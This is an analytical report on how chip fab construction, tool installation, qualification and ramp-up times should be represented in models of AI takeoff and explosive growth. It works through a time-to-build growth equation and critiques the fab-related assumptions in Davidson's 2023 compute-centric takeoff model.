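# Fab construction and ramp-up assumptions in models of AI takeoff and explosive growth

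## How chip capacity is added and what a model has to assume

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing all of it and more. Researchers build quantitative models of this period to estimate how long it might last. Some extend the models to the whole economy and ask whether output could grow explosively, meaning many times faster than the few per cent a year typical of rich countries now. Chips matter a great deal in all of these models because they determine compute, the computing capacity available for training new AI systems and running existing ones. Compute is the number of chips in the world multiplied by what each chip can do. The factories that make the chips, called fabs, limit how fast compute can grow.

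AI progress may also affect how quickly fabs are built. If AI systems and robots could do the work of chip engineers and construction crews, more compute would mean more labour for building fabs, and more fabs would mean more compute. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a loop in which robots build chip factories, the chips are used to train better AI, and the better AI designs better robots. Forethought estimates that training a new state-of-the-art AI system takes about three months and thinks that chip production probably has the longest lag. A model of this loop therefore has to assume how long a new fab takes. Two modellers who agree about everything else can make very different forecasts for the same decade if one assumes a year and the other assumes five.

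### From bare land to full output

A fab prints circuits onto thin silicon discs called wafers, which are then cut into chips. The most advanced AI chips need a leading-edge fab, one that can print the finest features in commercial production. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, builds many of these fabs, and most of the examples below are its projects.

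A new fab first needs a site and permits. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, lists what a site must offer: a large plot with little seismic activity, a skilled workforce, an airport and suppliers nearby, around five million gallons of water a day on some estimates, and as much electricity as 50,000 homes. Permits can delay a project before construction starts. Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'* covers three American projects, including a Micron memory fab in New York, that had not started construction because of environmental reviews and local protests. A company can complete much of this stage early by buying more land than it needs. For example, TSMC (2026) reported in January that it had just bought a second large plot in Arizona while it was still applying for permits for its fourth fab there.

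The next step is to build the shell, which is the building itself, and the cleanroom, the hall inside it where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. VerWey puts the shell at 20 to 40 per cent of the capital cost of a new fab. According to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, the engineering company Exyte, which builds fabs, says a fab takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Exyte blames slow permits and American crews not building around the clock. The comparison probably overstates Taiwan's advantage. TrendForce (2025) reports that the 19 months cover the construction of one recent Taiwanese fab, while the American figure runs from permits and design to the start of production.

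The tools arrive next, and most of the remaining money goes on them. The largest are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. ASML, the Dutch company that makes them, needs 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship a single machine. TSMC's second Arizona fab gives some idea of how long this stage and the next one last. The building was finished by January 2026. In October crews were still moving in and installing tools, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*, a Taiwanese press report, and TSMC expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027. That is about a year and a half from finished building to volume production, even though TSMC's customers are pressing it to hurry. Faster construction would not shorten this period, though faster tool installation might.

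Once the tools are in, engineers have to qualify the process. They run test wafers through hundreds of steps, measure the results and adjust the machines until the yield (the share of chips that work) is high enough to sell the chips. This takes a long time for a new process. TSMC (2026) plans "risk production" of A14, the generation after its 2-nanometer chips, for 2027, when customers would accept early wafers before the process is fully proven, and volume production for 2028. Engineers have less to work out when a fab copies a process already running elsewhere. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in January that defect rates in Arizona almost equalled those in Taiwan.

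The last stage is the ramp, in which output and yield climb to their planned level. It is easy to overlook because companies announce the start of volume production as if the work were complete. TSMC's 2-nanometer process entered volume production in late 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it accounted for only 8 per cent of the company's wafer revenue, and C.C. Wei expected capacity for the 2-nanometer family to more than double in 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Those figures cover several buildings at two sites, so they reflect both the ramp of each production line and the opening of new ones.

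### How long the whole thing takes

In April 2026, Wei told analysts on TSMC's earnings call that a new fab takes two to three years to build and "another one to two years to ramp it up" (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Together that makes three to five years. He did not say whether the count includes site selection and permits, so the time from the decision to build to full output may be longer.

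Wei has some reason to stress the difficulty, since TSMC benefits if customers believe that a newcomer cannot catch up quickly. He gave the fuller version of the estimate when asked about Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk is planning with Tesla and SpaceX. But TSMC also loses sales for every month its own fabs are late, and Wei said on the same call that he was trying to speed up its schedules. Terafab will be a useful test of his estimate. Musk plans a first test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, two to three years after he announced the project, though he has acknowledged considerable uncertainty about those dates.

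A much larger sample gives a shorter time. VerWey used an industry database to study all 635 fabs worldwide that were built on new sites, started construction in 1990 or later and reached production by the end of 2020. They took an average of 682 days, or about 1.9 years, from the start of construction to the start of production. Regional averages ranged from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia, with South Korea at 620 and the Americas at 736. Size made little difference, with regional averages between 655 and 731 days for fabs able to start at least 100,000 wafers a month.

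This average is below Wei's range for several reasons. The sample covers fabs of every type, many of them older and simpler than a leading-edge plant today. The measured time excludes permits and planning, and it ends at first production, before the ramp. The sample also omits projects still unfinished at the end of 2020, which removes some of the slowest. A modeller estimating build times for leading-edge fabs today should probably treat 1.9 years as the minimum construction time under ordinary conditions and use Wei's figures for the central case.

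Mean construction time in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. In China it fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, even as the number of projects grew from 75 to 95. Taiwan averaged 642 days in the 2010s. Physical limits probably don't explain a nine-month gap between the United States and Taiwan in the same decade, which suggests that rules, working hours and practice account for a good part of the delay. Robots that work at night could plausibly remove some of it. But no region averaged less than 1.6 years over the three decades, so there is no example in these data of human builders routinely finishing fabs in months.

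TSMC's recent projects allow a rough check, although the company's public dates mark different events at different sites.

| TSMC fab | From | To | Time between | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | Plan announced, 2020 | Volume production, fourth quarter of 2024 | About four to five years | DIGITIMES; TSMC |
| Arizona, second fab | Building complete by January 2026 | Volume production planned for the third quarter of 2027 | About a year and a half or more | TSMC; Observer |
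| Kumamoto (Japan), second fab | Construction under way by January 2026 | Volume production planned for 2028 | About two years or more | TSMC; TSMC |
| Tainan (Taiwan), 3-nanometer fab | Announcement, October 2026 | Production planned for the first half of 2028 | 15 to 20 months | NOWnews |

Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* gives the same production date for the Tainan fab, which looks like a counterexample to Wei's own rule. However, TSMC may have prepared the site or started work before the announcement. The fab will also use a process that TSMC has run in volume for years, in a city where it already makes 3-nanometer chips. If TSMC meets the date, the case will show how quickly an experienced builder can expand in a familiar location. Arizona's first fab is at the other extreme, because TSMC had never built a leading-edge fab in the United States. Explosive growth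 would need both kinds of project, since existing sites eventually run out of land, power and water.

### Better chips and more chips

The world can add compute by making more chips or by making each chip better, and the two routes have different delays. In its simplest form:

new compute per year = wafers per year × compute per wafer

New fabs raise the first factor. Better chips raise the second, but only for wafers made after the improvement, since chips already in data centres stay as they are. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates the two routes into a "chip technology" loop, which covers research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and a "chip production" loop, which covers AI and robots building more chips. The paper predicts that production will automate last and have the longest lags.

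That ordering is right for a new design that uses an existing process. Nvidia can design a better chip and send it to a fab that already runs the process, without building a new fab. Design, testing and commercial release still take time, which Tom Davidson calls the hardware adoption delay in his 2023 takeoff model. Some process improvements also fit into existing plans. TSMC's A13, a refinement of A14, shrinks the printed pattern by 3 per cent in each direction, which saves about 6 per cent of chip area, and customers can carry over their A14 designs.

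Wei said in July 2026 that developing a new process generation such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years, compared with the three to five years he gives for another fab. Even if AI did all of the A14 development overnight, TSMC would still have to build and ramp up the capacity. The gain per generation is also modest. A14 is expected to offer close to 20 per cent more density than the 2-nanometer process, with either 10 to 15 per cent more speed at the same power or 25 to 30 per cent less power at the same speed. By comparison, TSMC expects to more than double its 2-nanometer capacity in a single year. A single short delay for "better hardware" is therefore a reasonable modelling assumption for new chip designs but a poor one for new processes.

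Existing fabs can also produce more AI chips, even if the chips themselves don't improve. TSMC is converting 5-nanometer tools in Tainan to 3-nanometer work, and it plans to close two old fabs and reuse the space. It can also switch production lines from other products to AI chips. AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computation, brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and the rest came from phone chips, ordinary processors and other products. If AI companies outbid the other buyers, the supply of AI chips can grow faster than the number of fabs for some years. Packaging, the step that joins finished chips and memory into one unit, may limit this growth sooner, since Wei said in July that tight packaging capacity was already limiting his customers' growth. A model that ties AI chips strictly to new fabs will understate growth at the start of a takeoff.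 Extrapolating from a period of reallocation will overstate later growth, because the capacity left to reallocate runs out.

### Five ways to put a fab into a model

No takeoff model follows a fab through all of these stages. Modellers compress them into one or two parameters, in one of five ways:

- A fixed delay puts a set time between the decision to add capacity and the chips that result, which is how Forethought reasons about time lags in its account of the three intelligence explosions.
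- A capped growth rate limits how much chip production can rise in a year, and Davidson's takeoff model uses one for the period after governments and companies see AI's economic value.
- An adjustment cost makes each extra unit of capital dearer the faster investors try to add it, as in GATE, a growth model from the research institute Epoch AI.
- A ratio of capital to output states how much machinery and building an economy needs for each unit of yearly production, and Binder's estimate for an automated economy takes this from official input-output tables.
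- An outside forecast supplies the number of chips year by year from a projection made separately, as in AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025.

A fixed delay determines when the first extra wafer arrives but doesn't limit how many fabs a company can start at once, and TSMC now has nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants in progress around the world. A capped growth rate limits the total but can let the first new wafers appear immediately. The stages above support both limits, because each building takes years to construct, equip and qualify, and all of them depend on the same few toolmakers, whose deliveries Wei has been trying to speed up.

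An adjustment cost lets a model add capacity faster by spending more. Wei's refrain of "no shortcuts" directly challenges that assumption, at least for an industry that people run. A ratio of capital to output includes no waiting time unless the modeller adds one, so it can produce a fast doubling even when every factory takes years to finish. The outside forecast can instead understate growth, because it usually starts from the industry's present plans, which don't include robots that build fabs.

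## How a construction delay becomes a doubling time

A model of explosive growth needs both the time it takes to build a factory and the rate at which the industry starts new capacity relative to its existing capacity, because construction time alone does not determine how quickly the industry doubles. An industry whose factories each take one year to build will still take ten years to double if it only starts new capacity worth 7.4 per cent of its existing capacity each year. An industry whose factories take three years to build can double in about 2.4 years if it starts enough of them.

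### The delay equation

K is the amount of capital in operation, meaning the fabs, robots and machines that an automated economy uses to make more of the same. The economy starts building new capital at a rate of aK units per year, so if a = 0.693, an economy with 100 units in operation starts new ones at a rate of 69.3 per year. The value of a depends on how productive the capital is and how much of its output goes into expansion. Each new unit begins operating L years after its construction starts, and for simplicity nothing wears out.

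The capital that begins work today was started L years ago, by whatever capital was at work then. In symbols:

growth of K per year, now = a × (K as it was L years ago)

If capital grows steadily at rate g, it was smaller L years ago by a factor of e^(gL). Dividing both sides by today's K gives g = a × e^(−gL), which rearranges to:

g × e^(gL) = a

The growth rate appears twice because the effect of the delay depends on how fast the economy is growing. In a fast-growing economy, today's new factories were started when the capital stock was much smaller. *Transient Reviving Dynamics with an Exact Solution for Delay Differential Equations* (Ohira and Ohira, 2023) gives the closed-form solution, which in the notation used here is g = W(aL)/L. W is the Lambert W function, which returns the number w for which w × e^w equals the input. The doubling time is then 0.693/g.

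The table takes an economy that would double every year if new capital started work at once (a = 0.693) and adds a delay.

| Delay (L) | Growth rate (g) | Growth over one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 100% | 1.00 years |
| 1 year | 0.444 | 56% | 1.56 years |
| 2 years | 0.347 | 41% | 2.00 years |
| 3 years | 0.290 | 34% | 2.39 years |
| 5 years | 0.225 | 25% | 3.08 years |

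The two-year row is easy to check by hand. If capital doubles every two years, the factories opening today were started when capital was half its current size. Growth is then half of 0.693, or 0.347, and capital growing at that rate does double in two years. The doubling time is shorter than the sum of the two-year wait and the original one-year doubling time because the economy keeps starting new factories while earlier ones are unfinished. If 10 per cent of capital wears out each year, the doubling time in this row rises from 2.0 to 2.4 years.

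The equation applies only where new capital helps to build more capital. Suppose chipmakers expand by 20 per cent a year because outside demand grows by 20 per cent a year. A longer construction time then makes every new fab arrive later, but capacity still grows by 20 per cent a year. The chip industry today is probably closer to this case, since people build the fabs. A delay starts to reduce the growth rate once AI and robots do enough of the building that chips from new fabs help to build more fabs.

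### A delay is not a floor

An economy with two-year construction can double in less than two years. If L stays at two years and a is ten times higher, at 6.93, the doubling time falls to about 0.7 years, so capital doubles almost three times before a factory started today makes anything.

This is possible because so many factories are under construction at once. In steady growth, the ratio of unfinished to working capital is e^(gL) − 1. When the doubling time equals the delay, there is one unfinished factory for each working one. In the tenfold case there are about six, so an industry with 20 working fabs would be building about 120 more. A modeller who relies on growth this fast has to explain where the tools, land and electricity for all those sites come from.

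Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that growth in robots and factories will be slower than growth in AI capability, partly because the loop in which robots make more robots has a longer time lag. The equation supports the direction of that argument. *On stochastic differential equations with random delay* (Krapivsky, Luck and Mallick, 2011) notes that the growth rate falls steadily as a constant delay gets longer. The rate never reaches zero, though, and it also depends on how productive capital is, so an economy with a long lag can outgrow one with a short lag if its capital is sufficiently more productive.

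The delay does set the earliest date at which a speed-up can show. Suppose that *a* suddenly rises tenfold in the economy that doubles every two years with a two-year delay. For two years, working capital follows the same path as before, because all the factories opening in that period were started before the rise. Then the first of the extra factories open and capital doubles in a little over three months. Growth slows again after that, because the factories opening late in the fourth year were started in the second year, when the capital stock was still small. At the end of the fourth year the growth rate is about 0.63, well below its long-run value of 0.98, and it then picks up again.

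Economists call this kind of delay "time-to-build". Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous Growth and Time-To-Build*, added it to an AK model, in which output is proportional to capital, and proved that the economy approaches a single steady growth path through oscillations that shrink relative to the trend. *Some Special Cases in the Stability Analysis of Multi-Dimensional Time-Delay Systems* (2014) cites a proof that the principal branch of W always gives the dominant solution to a delay equation of this type, and that branch gives the steady rate in the table. The steady rate is therefore a good guide to a long expansion but a poor guide to its first few years, which matter most for takeoff forecasts.

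### Doubling productivity does not halve the doubling time

With no delay, doubling a would halve the doubling time. With a two-year delay, raising a from 0.693 to 1.386 only cuts the doubling time from 2.0 to about 1.4 years. The economy starts twice as many factories, but each still takes two years to open, and the faster the economy grows, the smaller those factories are relative to it by the time they open.

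The equation also gives the value of a needed for a chosen doubling time T:

a = (0.693 / T) × 2^(L/T)

For a doubling time of one year, each extra year of delay doubles the value of a that the economy needs. A two-year delay requires four times the no-delay value, a three-year delay eight times and a five-year delay 32 times. Small disagreements about construction time can therefore matter a lot for forecasts of annual doublings, but much less for forecasts of a doubling every decade.

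Shortening the delay alone also has a limited effect. If a stays at 0.693 and the delay falls from two years to one, the doubling time falls from 2.0 to 1.56 years. Doubling a and halving the delay together bring it down to 1.0, because every step in the loop then happens twice as fast. In a model where AI makes factories twice as productive, robots might also shorten construction, but qualifying a new process may not speed up by the same factor. If any part of the delay stays fixed while the rest halves, the doubling time falls by less than half.

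### Ramps and spending spread over time

So far, each factory has gone from nothing to full output in a day. A fab takes a year or more to ramp up. If output rises in a straight line over R years, the average piece of capacity arrives R/2 years after the first piece, so the ramp acts roughly like an added delay of half its length. With a = 0.693, a two-year delay followed by a two-year ramp should behave like a three-year delay, which has a doubling time of 2.39 years. The exact equation for a straight-line ramp is:

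g = a × e^(−gL) × (1 − e^(−gR)) / (gR)

It gives 2.37 years, so the shortcut is good enough for most purposes. The true figure is slightly lower because capacity that arrives early has more time to help build further capacity. The same effect occurs in epidemics when some infections pass on quickly and others slowly. *Modelling preventive measures and their effect on generation times in emerging epidemics* links an epidemic's growth to the time between infections using the Euler–Lotka equation, which gives short intervals more weight.

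*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against very fast growth, includes a model in which the delay varies. Investment adjusts gradually towards its desired level, so some new capital arrives almost immediately and some arrives very late. When the average lag is 1/a, growth falls to about 62 per cent of the no-delay rate, compared with 57 per cent for a fixed delay of the same length. The paper concludes that the effect can be "safely ignored" because uncertainty about the economy's productivity and savings is much larger.

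That seems fair if the question is whether growth will be several times faster than it is now. It is less convincing for forecasting dates, because growth at 62 per cent of the original rate makes every doubling take 1.6 times as long. The delay can also determine whether growth reaches the paper's own threshold for explosive growth, a rate of 0.3 per year. In an economy that would double every year without delays, a fixed three-year delay lowers the rate to 0.290, just under the threshold, while a gradual lag averaging three years lowers it to 0.342.

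*The AI Industrial Explosion*, an estimate of how fast a fully automated economy could grow, points out that builders commit materials throughout a project rather than all at the start. The first materials are tied up for the full construction time and the last for almost none of it, so the effective lag is only roughly half the construction time.

A simple example supports this rule. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) considers a machine that takes one cycle to build a copy of itself. The population doubles every cycle if each copy starts work only when complete, but grows by a factor of e, or 2.718, if each finished part goes to work immediately. Treating the first case as a delay of half a cycle gives a factor of 2.02 per cycle, very close to the true factor of 2.

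Under these two rules, only half of C.C. Wei's three to five years for building and ramping up a fab would count if spending were spread evenly over construction, so L would be between 1.5 and 2.5 years. The real figure could be lower, since most of the money goes on tools that arrive late in the project, or higher, because toolmakers need time to build their machines before shipping them. Putting the full three to five years into the equation probably overstates the drag on steady growth. But the first extra wafers still take the whole construction time to appear.

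### Annual production and the stock of chips

A finished fab adds to annual chip production, while compute depends on the stock of chips, which is all the chips already made and still in use. Production and the stock grow at the same rate when growth has been steady for a long time. When production growth speeds up, the stock's growth rate rises more slowly, because most of the chips in use were made before the change.

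Suppose annual chip production has doubled every two years for a long time, then starts doubling every year. At that point, the stock of chips equals about 2.9 years of current production, ignoring chips that wear out. A year later, production has doubled but the stock has grown by only 50 per cent. The stock takes 1.58 years to double the first time, 1.22 the second and 1.10 the third, so its doubling time takes several years to approach one year.

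This lag comes on top of the construction delay and the ramp. Better robots would first lead to more fab projects, then to more wafers per year, and only after that to a noticeably larger stock of chips. A forecast that uses the doubling time of annual production as the doubling time of compute will therefore overestimate growth at the start of an acceleration. The error is smaller if data centres retire old chips quickly or if new chips are much better than old ones, because recent production then makes up more of the world's compute and the stock catches up sooner. The stock also lags when production growth slows. Even if production stopped growing, the stock would keep growing as long as fabs made more chips than data centres retired.

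## Davidson's takeoff model: its growth rate for chip production and its hardware delay

Tom Davidson published his model of AI takeoff in 2023, while he worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Epoch AI wrote the code and published *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which introduces a website where anyone can change the inputs and rerun the model. The model estimates how long the world would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The median across 10,000 simulations is about three years, the bottom of the range C.C. Wei gives for building and ramping up a single fab.

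Davidson makes two assumptions that depend on fabs. He assumes that world chip production can grow by about 22 per cent a year once people take AI seriously enough, and that a new chip design takes a year to reach the market.

### What the model calculates

Davidson measures AI progress by the effective compute in the largest training run, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. The long summary that Open Philanthropy published breaks this into three factors:

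effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, so FLOP per dollar measures how much computation chips deliver for their price. Davidson's best guess is that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20 per cent of them. Takeoff lasts roughly as long as the product of the three factors takes to grow 10,000-fold. Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add, and he can estimate each one separately.

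He then splits the spending into the world's total spending on chips and the share of those chips that the largest training run uses. He treats the total as a number of chips rather than a sum of money. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the full account of the model, argues that after wake-up, buyers will want more chips than the industry can make, so production will determine how fast the total grows. He ignores the effect of that shortage on chip prices. The 22 per cent is therefore an estimate of how fast the industry can expand, even though it appears in the model as growth in spending.

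Wake-up is the point at which governments and companies see AI's economic value and invest as fast as they can. In the model it comes when AI can readily automate 6 per cent of cognitive tasks. From then on, leaving aside any help from AI itself, Davidson expects these growth rates:

| Factor | Growth rate after wake-up | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips made per year | 22% | 3.2 years |
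| Share of the world's chips in the largest training run | About 75%, until it reaches a limit | 0.9 years |
| Software efficiency | 31% | 2.2 years |
| Chip quality (FLOP per dollar) | About 23% at first, rising slowly towards 88% | 3 years, falling towards 0.8 |

New chips provide only about a seventh of the total growth at first. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run matters much more, because a developer that goes from using 0.1 per cent of them to using 1 per cent gets ten times the compute without any new fabs. Davidson thinks this share could grow tenfold to a thousandfold before it reaches a realistic maximum of about 10 per cent of the world's compute. At 75 per cent a year, a tenfold increase takes about three years, though one passage of the report puts the rate at 110 per cent, which would take two. Once the share stops growing, new chips account for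 more than a quarter of the remaining growth, so the assumption about fabs matters more in a long takeoff than in a short one.

### Where the 22 per cent comes from

Davidson looked for cases that might show how fast chip production can grow when the world is trying as hard as it can. He found four, took a range from each and averaged the midpoints of three of them.

| Reference class | Growth rate he found | Range he took from it | Midpoint |
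|---|---|---|---|
| World semiconductor revenue | 6–18% | 5–20% | Not used |
| TSMC revenue | 14–29% | 15–30% | 22.5% |
| Munitions production in wartime | 20–45% | 20–30% | 25% |
| Time to build a fab | 14–35% | 10–25% | 17.5% |

The three midpoints average 21.7 per cent, which Davidson rounds to 22. These rates are instantaneous, so production growing at 22 per cent rises by about 25 per cent over a year.

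World semiconductor revenue grew at 6 per cent a year from 2012 to 2020 and at 18 per cent from 2018 to 2020. Davidson considers this evidence the least informative of the four, because demand normally limits the industry's sales and would be far higher after wake-up. The 18 per cent rate could also reflect a brief spike in demand that the industry did not meet by making more chips.

TSMC is a better guide because a single company can keep growing by taking customers from its rivals, even when total demand is flat. Its revenue grew at 14 per cent a year from 2011 to 2021 and at 29 per cent from 2019 to 2021. Davidson doubts that the faster growth came only from higher prices, since TSMC's capital spending was on course to grow at 35 per cent a year from 2018 to 2022. But its workforce grew at only 8 per cent, and he would be surprised if a company could sustain 30 per cent growth in output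 for long without hiring faster. TSMC's growth is also a somewhat optimistic guide because TSMC can recruit experts from its rivals, which the industry as a whole can't do.

Most of the countries that fought in the Second World War raised munitions output by between 20 and 45 per cent a year, and the United States reached 80 per cent from a much lower base. This is the only one of the four cases in which governments wanted as much output as they could get at almost any price, so it resembles wake-up most closely on the demand side. Munitions are much less similar to chips, however. Governments got much of the increase by refitting existing factories, and Davidson points out that nobody can refit an ordinary factory to make cutting-edge chips, so he lowered the top of his range from 45 to 30 per cent.

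Davidson also considered the market for AI chips, which was growing at about 30 per cent a year, but gave it little weight because he suspected that AI chips were displacing other chips rather than adding to total production. That is not a good reason here, because the model's central estimate of the world's compute counts only discrete GPUs, the separate graphics processors used for much of the computing in AI. A production line that switches from phone chips to GPUs therefore adds to the model's compute without a new fab. Elsewhere in the report, Davidson guesses that spending on discrete GPUs will grow about fivefold by 2030 on existing trends, which is about 20 per cent a year if the count starts in 2022. If so, wake-up barely speeds up the supply of GPUs in his model. The 22 per cent looks reasonable for total chip production over a decade or more, but is probably too low for AI chips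 in the first few years, while production lines can still switch from other chips.

The average depends little on the choice of reference classes. Including semiconductor revenue would lower it to 19 per cent (a doubling time of 3.6 years), and leaving out the time to build a fab would raise it to 24 per cent (2.9 years). This stability is only limited support for the average, because Davidson chose the ranges by judgement and they overlap. He describes the numbers in this part of the report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

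Davidson would be surprised if the true growth rate for chip production were below 10 per cent or above 40 per cent a year. At 10 per cent, production doubles every 6.9 years, which he thinks is very slow for a world doing its best to expand. At 40 per cent, it doubles every 1.7 years, which he thinks is very fast for a complicated process that needs workers with specialised skills. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the post in which he announced the model, lists the difficulty of scaling up chip production among the reasons takeoff might last more than five years.

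Davidson stops this growth in chip production when the world spends 10 per cent of its annual output on compute, or about $10 trillion a year at the time he wrote. That was about 18 times the semiconductor industry's revenue, a level that growth of 22 per cent a year would reach in about 13 years. His simulations usually reach full automation before the limit matters.

### Building time as doubling time

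Davidson's evidence is weakest for the reference class that deals directly with fabs. He writes that "from a quick google, estimates vary from 2 - 5 years", and cites three web pages. He cites a 2002 trade-magazine article on the website of DPR, a construction company, for a figure of more than two years, and an ExtremeTech article about the chip shortage for three to five years. The third page describes a single TSMC fab that took two and a half years.

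That third page is McLellan (2013), *How Long Does it Take to Go From a Muddy Field*, a post on the chip industry website SemiWiki. TSMC broke ground on the fab, in Taichung, in June 2010. Crews spent 12 months on the building and cleanrooms and another 10 moving in equipment and qualifying the process. Fab 15, as it is called, made no production wafers in the first quarter of 2012, but by the fourth quarter it was making 50,000 a month, its full capacity at that point. McLellan counts about 30 months from groundbreaking to full volume, even though the site, the team and the technology were all new.

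The two and a half years therefore include the ramp. Construction alone took 22 months, close to VerWey's worldwide average of 1.9 years. Wei's three to five years also include the ramp, while the Exyte figures reported by Tom's Hardware do not. Davidson's range of two to five years fits this evidence quite well for such a quick search. But the range mixes two quantities, since its low end covers only construction and its high end also includes a slow ramp.

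Davidson then assumes that the number of fabs doubles in the time it takes to build one. A two-year building time gives a growth rate of 0.693/2, or 35 per cent, and a five-year building time gives 14 per cent. His reasoning, given in a footnote, is that the staff of each existing fab use their expertise to help build another and meanwhile train the people who will work there. He says the assumption feels aggressive, and he lowers the range to 10–25 per cent.

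The delay equation makes the doubling time equal to the building time only if one fab is always under construction for each fab in operation, which matches Davidson's picture of each fab helping to build one more. The doubling time would be 1.7 times the building time if the staff of a working fab could support only half a new one, and 0.63 times if they could support two.

If capacity grows at 6 per cent a year, the rate of semiconductor revenue growth from 2012 to 2020, and fabs take two years to build, the industry needs only about one unfinished fab for every eight in operation. Having one unfinished fab for every one in operation would mean roughly eight times as much construction relative to the size of the industry. TSMC has made a smaller increase. McLellan reports that it used to build about one fab phase (a section of a fab with its own production lines) per year and had gone up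 to three by 2013. One company tripling its construction in a good market is some evidence that the industry could build much more in parallel, but all the other companies would need tools from the same suppliers at the same time.

The ratio of unfinished to working fabs, e^(gL) − 1, shows how much construction Davidson's central estimate and his two bounds would need. The formula holds for any steady growth, whatever causes it, as long as old fabs don't close.

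| Growth rate | Two-year building time | Three-year building time | Five-year building time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3 or 4 | 6 |
| 22% | 6 | 9 | 20 |
| 40% | 12 | 23 | 64 |

*Unfinished fabs for every ten fabs in operation*

Growth of 22 per cent looks achievable for a determined industry if a new fab takes two years to build. It would be much harder if a fab takes five years, because the industry would then need twice as many fabs under construction as in operation. Growth of 40 per cent seems out of reach with a five-year building time. Davidson's upper bound therefore makes sense mainly for an industry that builds fabs as fast as Taiwan does.

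In the model, wake-up also raises the growth rate of chip production immediately, before the first extra fabs open. If production would actually have kept growing at 6 per cent for three more years, the model's figure for annual production would be about 60 per cent too high by the end of that period. That is a large error for a forecast of the chip market but a small one for a takeoff forecast, where effective compute has to grow 10,000-fold. The error would be smaller still if the industry was already expanding quickly before wake-up, or if it could switch existing production lines to AI chips while new fabs were being built.

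### The hardware adoption delay

The other fab assumption concerns chip quality. Davidson defines the hardware adoption delay as the number of years between a chip's design and its commercial release. His best guess is one year. His conservative value, which makes takeoff slower, is 2.5 years, the time needed to build a new fab. His aggressive value is zero, which applies if existing production lines can print the better designs almost immediately.

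The 2.5-year figure matches the time McLellan gives for Fab 15, and Davidson may have taken it from there. He says the one-year value is an average over improvements that need new fabs and improvements that don't. If the delay is 2.5 years for the first group and zero for the second, a one-year average means that 40 per cent of improvements need a new fab. Davidson doesn't support the one-year value with evidence about the actual proportion.

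This average combines two different delays, and the difference matters over short periods. In the first year after a burst of AI-driven research, the chips on sale would already include new designs that work on existing production lines, but the model, with its one-year delay, would include none of them. Two years after the burst, the model would include all of the improvements, even though those that need a new fab would not yet be available. These errors only partly cancel out.

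The delay matters more as research speeds up. When chip quality doubles every three years, chips released after a one-year delay are about 20 per cent worse than the newest designs. In the simulations summarised by Open Philanthropy, the median doubling time for chip quality is 0.3 years one year before full automation. At that rate, a one-year delay would leave the chips on sale about ten times worse than the newest designs. The delay could therefore become one of the main limits on hardware progress late in a takeoff, although it hardly matters today.

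At the start, the one-year delay in adopting new hardware matters much less than the lag between raising research spending and improving hardware. Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. After wake-up, he expects annual research spending to grow at 17 per cent instead of 5. Because the cumulative total includes decades of earlier spending, its growth rate takes about eight years to exceed 10 per cent. AI can shorten this research lag by doing the work of many more researchers, but the model doesn't include a way for AI to shorten the adoption delay.

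In an online discussion, a reader asked Davidson whether the model had another parameter for the time companies need after a chip's release to manufacture hundreds of thousands of the new chips and build a supercomputer. Davidson replied that it did not, but that new chips still take months or years to make up a significant part of the world's compute, because the model tracks annual production separately from the stock of chips already in use.

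That answer leaves out the time fabs take to ramp up a new production process. The lag he describes would exist even if every fab switched to the new chips on the day of release. A ramp like that of TSMC's 2-nanometer process adds to that lag, because fabs make few of the new chips while it lasts. The model therefore understates the delay for any improvement that needs a new process.

The reader also asked about the companies that supply the fabs. If chip designs improved very quickly, chipmakers would need new machines, and the toolmakers might first have to build factories to make them. Davidson agreed that this could make the delay significantly longer than he estimated. He also agreed that longer hardware delays would make software relatively more important to the speed of takeoff, since developers can adopt a better algorithm without waiting for a factory.

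These points are a reason to try delays well above 2.5 years, but it is unclear whether the published simulations did. The notes to the public code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, describe the conservative and aggressive values as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, which would allow some values outside them. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, however, the 10,000 simulations drew each input from between its conservative and aggressive values. If so, none of them used a delay longer than 2.5 years. Wei's three to five years is longer than the "conservative" value of 2.5 years, so that value is not very conservative for a chip that needs a new leading-edge fab.

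### Whether AI speeds up fab building in the model

In Davidson's model, AI makes chip production grow faster, but only indirectly. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical account on the model's website, sets out three production functions, equations that relate output to inputs such as labour, machinery and compute. They cover ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research, but not chipmaking or fab construction. AI can take over tasks in all three areas, so it can improve chip designs and make the whole economy more productive, but no equation represents AI engineers finishing a fab sooner.

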